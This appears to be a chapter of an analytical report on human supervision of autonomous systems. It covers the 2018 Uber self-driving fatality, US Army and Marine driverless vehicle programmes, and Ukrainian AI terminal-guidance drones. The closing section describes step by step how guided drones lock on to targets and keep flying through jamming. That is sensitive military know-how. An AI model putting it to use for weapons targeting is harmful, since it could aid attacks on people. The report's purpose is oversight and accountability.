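Warning people that software makes mistakes takes little effort, but is probably not enough to make them correct its errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* describes an experiment in which people classified patterns of dark and light cells, either alone or with a simulated AI that gave wrong advice on one type of pattern. On that type, people with the AI made errors 35% of the time without a warning and 32% with one, compared with 4% for people working alone. In the second phase, the rates were 24%, 15% and 6%, respectively, so the warning seems to have reduced the lasting effect of the bad advice more than its immediate effect. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, also followed wrong suggestions after being told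 that the system was unreliable.

There is more evidence for longer training, though much of it comes from comparing different people. The cadets and the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than others did, but they may have differed in other ways too. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a moderate background in AI relied on it most, so a short introduction to AI might make a complete novice more willing to follow it. The survey cannot establish this either, because nobody in it took a course.

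The content of the training probably matters as much as its length. The Army had taught its Patriot crews to trust the system, and more of the same training would not have helped them. Letting soldiers see the software fail is a better start, but *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that even physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. A direct test would assign soldiers at random to different courses and count how many wrong labels each group accepts and how many right ones it rejects, soon after the course and again some months later.

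## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. Newsday (2023) calls the crash the first fatal collision involving a fully autonomous car.

This civilian crash is relevant to military vehicles because the software misclassified a person and the human supervisor failed to step in. The supervisor's failure was an error of omission, which most of the experiments on wrong advice could not measure. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed both failures from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Public accounts of the Patriot shootdowns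 and the Minab strike are much less detailed.

### The last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The road was dry and lit by street lamps. It had a 45 mph speed limit and no crosswalk where Herzberg crossed. The table follows the NTSB's timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|---|
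| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Car travels at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary | No response |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No response |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | No response |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No response |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No response |
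| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around her is no longer possible; a one-second delay on braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Delay ends; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Vasquez turns the wheel; car travels at 39 mph |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the impact, mostly for a right turn ahead.

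The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software repeatedly discarded its record of her movement. It predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a "goal" typical of its category, such as following the lane for a vehicle in a lane. Whenever the software changed an object's category, it ignored the object's earlier positions. It then treated Herzberg as standing still or, if the new category lasted, as travelling along the next lane like ordinary traffic. Her successive positions would have shown that she was walking towards the car's lane.

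The correct label might not have been enough either. The software could recognise pedestrians, but it assigned them the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk. It might still have predicted a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people crossed elsewhere. Its operators routinely encountered them, and it used motorised dummies to simulate pedestrians in operator training.

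To avoid a collision, a vehicle mainly needs to know where an object is going, whereas a targeting system depends on the right category. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to allow for people crossing the road anywhere. In the company's simulation, the new version recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation is good evidence that Uber fixed this fault, but weak evidence of how the software would handle hazards it had not yet encountered.

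### Why the car did not brake

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than a set rate. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms, and expected the operator to take over during that second. But the system did not alert the operator when the second began.

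If the danger remained after the delay, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed only when that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The NTSB's preliminary report, quoted in KQED's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*, said that the system was not designed to alert the operator, but the final report describes an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact.

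Removing the delay alone would have helped only a little, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. By a rough calculation, immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. With Uber's limit, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph.

Braking gently when the label started switching, 3.8 seconds before impact, would have achieved more. Slowing at 2 metres per second squared, the car would have reached the crossing point nearly a second later, at about 24 mph. Vasquez might also have felt the car slow and looked up. The car would slow down needlessly more often, but a test programme can easily accept that.

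The Volvo's own emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on which system should have priority. Uber could therefore have solved the incompatibility before testing on public roads.

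### What the supervisor was doing

Vasquez had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console before the drive, and her account streamed a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, a camera inside it recorded her looking down towards the console 34% of the time, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no input.

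The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact and needed about 2 seconds to stop under full braking. That left 1.9 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking, or up to 3.5 seconds if the operator had seen her as soon as the sensors detected her. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article about the criminal case, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but an operator watching the road would have had a little more time than that.

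The NTSB's estimate may still be generous because an operator who sees a pedestrian first has to judge whether the software will brake, which an ordinary driver does not have to do. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, so even a conscientious operator might have waited for the car to react.

Automation complacency is psychologists' term for poor monitoring of a machine that seldom fails. The NTSB cites research showing that the less often a system fails, the worse people are at noticing when it does. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of complacency. This explains only part of it, because streaming a programme throughout a drive is also a deliberate breach of duty. Complacency may have contributed to that breach too, since dozens of uneventful trips could have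 persuaded her that it was safe.

### What Uber did to keep operators attentive

Uber gave operators at least three weeks of training, banned phone use, and told them to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake. Managers could check compliance by reviewing video from inside the cars, but they rarely did, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. They still found 18 operators who had broken the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash. She had received an award for her performance in late 2017.

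Uber had also removed a safeguard, the second employee who rode in each car until autumn 2017 and recorded unusual events on a laptop. The company then installed a tablet that made recording easier, gave both jobs to one person, and used the spare staff to run more cars. The second employee could have noticed a hazard, or at least discouraged the driver from watching television. According to Fortune (2019), other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two operators. Uber's self-driving unit also had no separate safety division.

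When testing resumed, Uber put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The system is a much better safeguard than a written rule because it can correct a lapse as it happens, but it cannot detect whether a driver facing the road is paying attention.

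### Who took the blame

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and inadequate measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. By law, the NTSB does not decide who is liable.

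Prosecutors found that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reports. The conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

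*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish's examples include the control room staff in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, whose instruments did not directly show the level of cooling water. She gives a counterexample in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses. Its operators could not see the malfunction, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

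Elish also discusses the Tempe crash, although she wrote before the NTSB's final report. She notes that media attention quickly turned to Vasquez, and that within days the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault. She also questions whether it was reasonable to give anyone the job of safety driver.

The concept fits the criminal case better than the crash as a whole. Vasquez could have taken control of the car by touching the brake, and she was watching a programme against company rules, so at least some of the blame was hers. But she did not choose the one-second delay, disable the Volvo's brakes or remove her colleague, and nobody who made those decisions faced charges. The technology was also criticised. The NTSB published its faults in detail, Arizona suspended Uber's testing, and Uber announced the sale of its self-driving unit in 2020.

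Prosecutors can more easily prove that one person watched television than that a series of management decisions caused a death, so prosecution alone is a poor way to hold organisations accountable for such systems. In the Patriot case, by contrast, US Central Command decided not to discipline the director who had ordered launchers to ready status. In both cases, an inquiry limited to the last person's mistake would have missed most of what needed fixing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition would require someone at Uber to understand how these safeguards depended on one another and to accept responsibility for the result.

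### Military test drives and remote supervision

An army that puts a safety driver in a test vehicle should measure that person's attention. It could stage hazards, such as a dummy crossing the route, and record how often and how quickly drivers intervene. It should also keep a separate emergency brake working and tell drivers exactly which hazards the software cannot handle. Someone outside the development team should have the authority to stop the tests, because a team under pressure to cover more miles has a reason to accept fewer safeguards.

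The vehicle can also alert its supervisor early when its classification is uncertain. Under the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, as Firlej and Taeihagh describe it, a weapon that cannot carry out an attack as its operators intend should stop or seek human input. A test vehicle could follow a similar rule by slowing and sounding an alert when the label of a nearby object keeps changing, and a combat setting could turn this rule off.

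Remote supervision makes the attention problem worse. A person who divides their time equally between two vehicles looks away from each for half the time, compared with Vasquez's 34%. With four vehicles, the figure is 75%, even if the supervisor never rests. A half-second delay on the data link would also use up more than a quarter of the 1.9 seconds available in Tempe. A remote supervisor can choose routes, help a stopped vehicle and end a mission, but at road speed the vehicle must do its own emergency braking.

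### Low speed on closed ground

The shortage of time does not apply to slow vehicles. The table shows how far a vehicle travels during a one-second delay and then while braking at 7 metres per second squared, ignoring the time the brakes take to reach full force.

| Speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 4.5 m | 1.4 m | 6 m |
| 25 mph | 11 m | 9 m | 20 m |
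| 43 mph | 19 m | 26 m | 46 m |

A loaded truck on mud brakes less sharply, but at 3 metres per second squared it would still stop from 10 mph within about 8 metres, including the distance it travels during the delay. Needless braking is also less dangerous at low speed, so engineers have less reason to suppress it. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and limited its tests to 25 mph. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing only on a one-mile loop.

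Closed ground also helps because a fence and a guard can keep out people who do not know that the vehicle is driving itself. Uber's failure to plan for people crossing away from a crosswalk would matter less there. But soldiers often work within a few metres of their vehicles, where even a 6-metre stopping distance may be too long, and a heavy truck can crush someone at walking pace. Safe driving on ground where nobody crosses also gives no evidence of how the vehicle would respond to someone crossing in front of it, as Herzberg did.

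## Driverless trucks and combat vehicles in the US Army and Marine Corps

Military vehicles often have to cross unmapped ground while an enemy tries to stop them, whereas the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg was on a street with lanes, lamps and a speed limit, on a route its operator knew well. Four US programmes have tried to automate military driving of this kind: the Army's supply trucks, its Robotic Combat Vehicle, an off-road research programme called RACER, and a Marine Corps anti-ship missile launcher. By the end of 2026, only the launcher had reached regular combat units.

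### Ground without lanes

Driving software can assume on a road that the lane continues and that anything solid in it is an obstacle, but neither assumption works in a field. Carnegie Mellon University's *Pushing Limits of Off-Road Autonomy in DARPA's RACER Program* (2022) describes a test vehicle that drove through high grass and over rocks and ruts while avoiding trees, ditches and lakes. If the software treats all vegetation as solid, the vehicle will never get across, and if it treats all vegetation as passable, the vehicle will eventually hit a stump. Engineers have to set a threshold between these errors, as they do for a target classifier.

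Dust scatters lidar pulses and hides objects from cameras. In a convoy, each truck drives through dust kicked up by the trucks ahead, so the last one has the worst view.

An enemy can also jam satellite navigation. RACER vehicles therefore build their own maps from on-board sensors as they drive, according to Digi24's *Pentagonul testează roboți de război care vânează ținte în grup, fără GPS*. Small errors in a vehicle's estimated position add up with this method. An error of 1% of the distance travelled would amount to 100 metres after 10 kilometres. The vehicle can still steer around a rock it detects, but it may enter a minefield or a village that its commander had ruled out.

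Remote driving leaves these judgments to a person but needs a data link. According to an executive at Forterra, a maker of self-driving software, cited by the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, sending video takes a lot of bandwidth and can reveal the vehicle to the enemy. The alternatives are preset routes or short commands similar to text messages. These make the vehicle harder to detect, but without video the supervisor can't see what is in front of it.

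An enemy can also exploit the driving rules. If a truck always stops for a human shape, a dummy on the track will halt a convoy in front of an ambush. The commander can turn that rule off, but a truck may then run over a child.

### Supply trucks that follow a leader

Roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan led the Army to look for ways to move supplies with fewer soldiers in the trucks, and one result was its leader-follower system. The U.S. Army's *The Future is now at JRTC* describes two soldiers in one vehicle leading four driverless trucks, and a goal of three soldiers (a driver, a vehicle commander and a gunner) leading nine. If each vehicle normally has a crew of two, a five-vehicle convoy needs ten soldiers without the system and two with it.

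Following a leader is easier than finding a route because a person has already looked at the ground and driven over it. But with 50 metres between vehicles, the ninth truck is 450 metres behind the leader and, at 25 mph, reaches the same spot 40 seconds later. A child could walk onto the track in that time, and the soldiers in front would probably not notice, so each truck has to detect people by itself.

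The Army once expected to start producing leader-follower systems by 2024, according to Defense Daily's *Army To Produce 'Leader-Follower' Unmanned Capability Starting In 2024*. By 2021, one transport company had 60 of the systems to test. An Army officer reported more than 3,000 miles of robotic driving at an exercise called Project Convergence, according to Forterra's *Army Sees Progress with Leader-Follower Vehicle Technology*. That total covers three types of vehicle and two versions of the software, and it doesn't show how often a person had to take over.

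In 2023 the Army ended its leader-follower truck project and began returning the trucks to ordinary use, according to Breaking Defense's *Army closing down 'leader-follower' robotic truck development, eyeing commercial solutions* (2023). One contractor, Robotic Research (now Forterra), said it had received $53.1 million for the last five years of work. The Army still wanted driverless trucks but preferred to buy kits that companies had already developed. *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System* (Higgins, 2023) reports that three companies won agreements worth $14.8 million in December 2023 to supply four prototypes each.

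In 2026 the Army chose one of the three, Carnegie Robotics. It planned to give prototypes to a unit by about spring 2027, the middle of the fiscal year, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*. An earlier plan had set the date about half a year later. In its request for a proposal, which SamSearch (2026) reproduces, the Army expects to give Carnegie a ten-year production contract without further competition. The Army had already placed an $89 million order for trucks whose electronic controls can support self-driving, as Taylor (2025) reports in *Palletized Load System A2 vehicles ordered by U.S. Army from Oshkosh Defense*.

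MySetAside's *Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S)* (2026) lists three planned modes for the new trucks: convoy driving, teleoperation by a soldier, and waypoint navigation along a planned route. Good results in convoys are not enough reason to approve waypoint mode, because a convoy has a driver at the front who can judge the ground and waypoint mode does not.

The general in charge of Army logistics training expects the trucks to raise sustained deliveries by 50%, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping*. Trucks that drove 18 hours a day instead of 12 would achieve this. But in a convoy, someone has to drive the lead vehicle during the extra hours, so the Army would have to add lead crews or use waypoint mode more.

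### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025), the Army wanted driverless vehicles of up to 30 tons to scout for crewed vehicles and guard their flanks. Operators in crewed vehicles would control the RCVs. The Army hoped that better software might eventually let one operator control several, so at first each RCV would have needed at least one operator.

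According to Janes, a medium-sized prototype fired live rounds in June 2021. The driving software lagged, however. After the Army assessed off-road software in June 2024, an official said that "industry is nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy". Army leaders also conceded that soldiers could use the first robots only for limited types of mission.

In March 2025, Breaking Defense's *Army taps Textron's Ripsaw M3 for Robotic Combat Vehicle program, sources say* reported that Textron had won the competition. Within two months the Army had decided to halt the programme, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Army explained that it didn't want to commit to one company and pay almost $3 million per vehicle. Senator Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, called the decision "a real mistake", as Defense Daily's *Collins Slams Army's Decision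 To Cancel Robotic Combat Vehicle* reports.

The price was a serious objection because the Army had originally planned to treat the light RCV as expendable. A robot that needs a full-time operator is also harder to justify at that price, although the Army did not cite weak driving software as a reason.

The Army continued to look for the software separately, awarding three agreements for commercial self-driving systems and scheduling an evaluation for May 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Army announced a new command for autonomous systems, whose priorities for fielding by fiscal 2028 include combat vehicles. Manufacturers also seem to expect a market. Shephard Media's *AUSA 2026* (2026) describes several large driverless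 vehicles on display at an Army trade show that month, despite few concrete opportunities to sell them.

### RACER

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began RACER in 2021 to develop driving software for any off-road vehicle with suitable sensors. Army Technology reports that in March 2023, teams completed more than 55 runs with nobody on board, each about 4 to 11 miles long, at speeds of up to 25 mph. A safety operator supervised from a chase vehicle, according to DARPA's *RACER's off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023).

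DARPA later moved the software to a 12-ton vehicle. In October 2025, Army engineers used it in a demonstration with a rocket-propelled line of explosives that clears a path through a minefield. A month later, cavalry soldiers sent smaller RACER vehicles on long-range scouting missions in a live exercise. The programme manager said such robots could replace scouts who travel 12 or 15 kilometres into enemy territory.

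These accounts come from DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026), which also encourages private investment in the technology. It describes vehicles that crossed difficult ground without human intervention but does not give the number of failed runs. It is good evidence that soldiers could use the system, but weak evidence of its reliability.

DARPA also reports that engineers can now retrain the software for new terrain in a day instead of weeks. This would help a unit that moves from desert to forest. Faster retraining also makes oversight harder, because the retrained software may behave differently from the version that safety officials approved, and the officials would have only hours to check it.

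RACER ended in 2026 because DARPA had finished its planned research, but tests continued. On 15 October, at the request of US European Command, four vehicles searched for targets together at Fort Knox, Kentucky. OKDiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, which draws on an Army article, describes the test. An operator gave the group its mission after a simulated warning from satellite images. The lead vehicle detected a possible target and stopped, and two others moved up to cover it. After an operator approved the shot, a simulated rocket hit a target about 275 metres away.

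A DARPA adviser, Jason Gregory, said movement, detection and tracking were autonomous, but the robots would not fire until a human told them to. The team planned another test for December, this time with soldiers.

### A missile launcher with nobody on board

The Marine Corps' Navy-Marine Expeditionary Ship Interdiction System (NMESIS) fires anti-ship missiles from land. Its driverless vehicle, ROGUE-Fires, is a light tactical truck that carries two missiles. Marines drive the existing trucks by remote control or have them follow a lead vehicle, according to Inside Defense's *ROGUE-Fires to receive self-driving capability under new $30 million award*.

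Terrill (2026) reports in *Marine Corps creates first medium missile battalion* that Marines successfully tested the weapon, which then had a range of 130 nautical miles, in a 2021 exercise off Hawaii. Because the exercise tested the weapon, it provides little evidence of how well the truck drives. The Corps gave the system to one regiment in 2024 and another in 2025, and in October 2026 it announced that a third unit, an artillery battalion, would convert to it.

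The Marines are now buying self-driving versions. In 2026 they placed two orders worth a total of $92 million, according to Oshkosh Defense's *U.S. Marine Corps Expands Autonomous Fires Capability* (2026). The larger order is worth $70.6 million, according to the official notice reproduced in Joint Forces News' *New Oshkosh ROGUE-Fires Carriers Award* (2026). Because of budget delays, batteries will not have their planned 18 launchers each until fiscal 2033, Janes reports.

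ROGUE-Fires probably outlasted the RCV because it was useful before it could drive itself. A long-range launcher can follow a lead vehicle along a track and then wait, but a vehicle that scouts for tanks has to keep up with them across open country.

Separate systems also handle driving and firing. The Marine Corps buys the vehicle from Oshkosh, with Forterra's driving software, and the launcher unit and weapon control system from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. Billard's *Marines Lock In NMESIS Launcher Production* reports a Kongsberg contract from September 2026. Software can therefore drive the launcher into position while Marines decide through another system whether to fire. The two systems exchange some data, but a route-finding error would not necessarily cause a missile launch.

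### When driving decides who can be attacked

Moving a launcher changes which ships the Marines can hit. If a weapon has range *r*, a short move of distance *d* brings an area of about 2*rd* into range and takes an equal area out of range. The Naval Strike Missile's range is now 135 nautical miles (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *Marines Want Naval Strike Missiles With Double The Range*). Driving the launcher 10 nautical miles therefore brings about 2,700 square nautical miles into range, less than 5% of the 57,000 it covers. But an armed scout with a gun that reaches 300 metres can replace the entire area it can hit by driving 600 metres.

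Driving is therefore much more separate from targeting for the launcher than for the scout. Once a commander has chosen an island and a firing position, the launcher's route hardly affects who is within range. A scout's driving software affects who is within range each time the vehicle turns, even if a person approves each shot.

Someone still has to choose where to position the NMESIS launcher. In October 2026 the Marines took it to a Japanese island about 69 miles from Taiwan for an exercise, which was a political decision as well as a military one. In a war, a launcher beside a fishing village could draw return fire onto its residents. A sensible rule would let the software choose only the path between firing positions that a commander has approved.

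A scout's position also determines what its operator knows. At Fort Knox, the robot sent the operator a cropped image of each detection. Such an image may show a vehicle clearly but leave out the house next to it, which matters for judging proportionality. Before approving a shot, the operator needs to be able to ask for a wider view or move the robot to get a better one.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed they had to fire to save their own lives. If waiting would risk only an empty vehicle, the rules of engagement can require its operator to be more certain before firing. This doesn't hold if soldiers nearby depend on the robot for protection.

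### How many vehicles one person can supervise

| Programme | Who drives | People and vehicles | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army trucks | Soldiers in the lead vehicle; software in the others | Two soldiers lead four driverless trucks; the goal is three leading nine | Prototypes due with a unit in 2027 |
| RCV | An operator in a crewed vehicle | At least one operator for each vehicle | Halted in 2025; software work continues |
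| RACER | Software | A safety operator in a chase vehicle in 2023; operators in a control room for four vehicles in 2026 | Programme finished; tests continue |
| ROGUE-Fires | A remote driver or the driver of a lead vehicle; self-driving versions on order | One driver for each launcher under remote control | In service and in production |

Two retired Army leaders quoted by Military Times point out that a brigade can't use large numbers of driverless vehicles if each needs a soldier's constant attention. Most ground robots in Ukraine are still remotely operated or have limited autonomy. Even when vehicles need only occasional help, the average amount they need is a poor guide to how many one person can supervise, because several may need help at once. Suppose each vehicle needs help 10% of the time, at moments unrelated to the others. With four vehicles, two or more need help at once about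 5% of the time. With nine, this rises to about 23%. Jamming or an ambush would be much worse, because every vehicle would probably need help at the same moment.

In an Army simulation described by Military Times, 13 soldiers spent two weeks operating a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and smaller drones against a human opponent. Their self-rated workload stayed stable as missions became more complex. This is encouraging, but it took 13 people to operate a handful of machines, which is far from having one soldier supervise many. A soldier who feels comfortable may also have stopped noticing errors, so researchers should measure missed hazards as well as workload.

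### What an unarmed vehicle needs

The Army began a trial at Fort Benning, Georgia, in November 2026 to see whether commercial self-driving cars and vans could carry soldiers and supplies around its bases. Nieberg (2026), in *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas*, reports that people first drive the vehicles along approved routes to map them. El Cronista's *Robotaxis could be coming to US Army bases* adds that the routes leave out the airfield and ammunition supply points, and that each vehicle carries a safety driver until the Army allows it to run without one. These safety drivers will need to be checked for attention, which Uber neglected to do with its own.

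An approval should cover a particular vehicle, software version, mode, area and kind of weather. Test results from Georgia are weak evidence of how a vehicle will perform in snow. The Army planned separate tests of supply robots in Minnesota, according to *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* (Peck, 2026). After engineers retrain the software, the service should repeat at least the tests for stopping and for detecting people.

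The speed limit should depend on how far the sensors can reliably detect a person. If the vehicle takes *t* seconds to react and brakes at *a* metres per second squared, it can stop within a distance *s* only if its speed *v* satisfies

*vt* + *v*² / (2*a*) ≤ *s*.

A vehicle travelling at 25 mph on loose ground needs 32 metres to stop, assuming a one-second delay before it brakes and deceleration of 3 metres per second squared. If dust cuts reliable detection to 15 metres, it should go no faster than about 15 mph. The limit should be lower near homes, because people may step out from behind walls. If the commander can't accept the slower journey, the truck needs another route or a person walking ahead.

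An emergency stop that depends on the radio won't work if the link is lost, so soldiers beside the vehicle also need a physical button. Engineers can also make the vehicle stop if it receives no signal for, say, two seconds, though at 25 mph it would travel 22 metres before it began to brake. Stopping is usually the right response on a base, but in combat an enemy could halt a convoy by jamming its signal. Before each trip, the commander should choose whether a truck that loses its link stops, turns back or carries on, and should allow it to carry on only where it is unlikely to meet civilians.

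Driverless vehicles that carry the wounded need further rules, because a passenger may be unable to press a stop button, and a sudden stop under fire could kill them. In August 2026 the Army picked six companies to develop robots that can carry supplies forward and evacuate casualties, as John (2026) reports in *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations*.

In an Army trial that month, a driverless Ford pickup designed to clear mines also shot down attacking drones with an automated turret, according to Military Times' *Forterra partners with Hypercraft on autonomous vehicle for high-risk missions* (2026), which relies largely on the maker's account. Military Times reports that a person had to authorise the turret's fire. Even without a turret, someone must check that nobody is in the path of a mine-clearing charge before it explodes. A safety approval for an unarmed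 truck should therefore lapse when anyone adds a weapon or explosives.

If the ninth truck in a convoy hits a pedestrian, investigators may be tempted to blame the lead driver, who was 450 metres ahead and could not have seen it. This would be another case of Elish's "moral crumple zone". Before each trip, the Army should record who approved the software, who chose the route and speed, and who was supposed to watch the rear trucks. It also needs the vehicles' data. Because one company is supplying the truck software for ten years, the Army should secure access to that data in the contract, before an accident gives the company a reason to withhold it.

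## Drones and ground robots in Ukraine

The robots that DARPA tested at Fort Knox fired only after an operator approved the shot, so they needed a working data link at the moment of attack. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts such links. The Russian and Ukrainian armies therefore use onboard computers to steer some drones through the last stretch of their flight, and Ukraine has begun to use them to drive ground robots.

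### What happens when the link drops

The most common Ukrainian attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers into the target using live video from its camera. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers, describes portable Russian jammers that drown out radio signals within 200 to 300 metres of a valuable object, and larger ones that cover much wider areas. A drone flying at 120 km/h covers 33 metres a second, so it spends its last six to nine seconds inside a portable jammer's zone, just when the pilot most needs to correct its aim. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and Ukrainian jammers frequently disrupt Ukrainian drones. Even a working link can lag by two to three seconds.

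Besides using onboard guidance, a drone can overcome jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which keeps it under its pilot's control for the whole flight. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, describes Russia's growing use of such drones. But the cable limits how far the drone can fly and can snag or break.

A ground robot that loses its link can stop without crashing. But ground robots are easy targets because they are slow and mostly cross open terrain, according to UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission*. A robot that stops may therefore not survive long. To keep moving or turn back without a link, it has to navigate and avoid obstacles on its own.

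### From lock-on to impact

Russia and Ukraine have been working on drones that can hold a target by themselves since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group. This is called terminal guidance, or "last-mile" guidance in Ukraine. CSIS describes the steps for VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems:

1. The pilot enters a PIN, without which anyone who captures the drone cannot use its targeting function, and flies towards the target area.
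2. If jamming starts on the way, the pilot switches on a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through.
3. The pilot finds an object, checks it in an enlarged picture in the corner of the screen, and locks on.
4. The software takes over and flies the drone to the selected point.
5. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the path slightly, for example towards a tank's thinnest armour. If the link fails, the drone carries on alone.

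A module from another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, costs $50 to $100 and uses several programs for the fourth step. When the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target. One algorithm tracks the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline.

The pilot can select anything on the screen, such as a soldier or a bunker, and the software tracks it. The Kyiv Independent compares this to focus tracking in a digital camera. Software of this kind would follow a school bus the same way it would follow a tank, because it does not need to classify the object.

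VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes a strike near the Russian-held village of Borysivka. Scouts had seen signs of a Russian drone crew moving into abandoned warehouses, but jamming had defeated two attempts to strike them with ordinary drones. A pilot called Lipa then flew a guided drone, the Bumblebee, while his navigator compared the picture with a digital map and confirmed the building. Lipa locked on to it and handed control to the drone. The drone lost its link near the ground, and video from a second drone showed it hitting the outer wall. It was unclear whether the explosion had hurt anyone. This was a good use of terminal guidance because two people had checked the target and it was stationary.

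### How often guided drones hit

In July 2024, a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most FPV units hit their targets 30% to 50% of the time, but that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10%, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The official predicted a hit rate of about 80% with AI. The CSIS study reports that guidance raised the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and describes guided drones as three to four times more likely to succeed. The gain depends heavily on which pilots the guided drones are compared with.

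| Pilots without guidance | Their success rate | Gain if guidance raises it to 70–80% |
|---|---|---|
| New pilots (official, 2024) | 10% | 7 to 8 times |
| Typical range (CSIS, 2025) | 10–20% | 3.5 to 8 times |
| Highly skilled pilots (CSIS, 2025) | 30–50% | 1.4 to 2.7 times |

These rates come from interviews, some of them with companies that sell the equipment, not from a controlled comparison. Commanders may give guided drones to better crews or use them against easier targets. The two rates may also be measured differently, since a drone that crashes before its pilot finds a target counts as a failure for an unguided system but might not count as a failure of the guidance. Success means landing within what operators call a "reasonable impact radius", and a hit that close may disable a tank without destroying it. Guidance very plausibly helps a lot against jamming, but the exact figures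 deserve little confidence.

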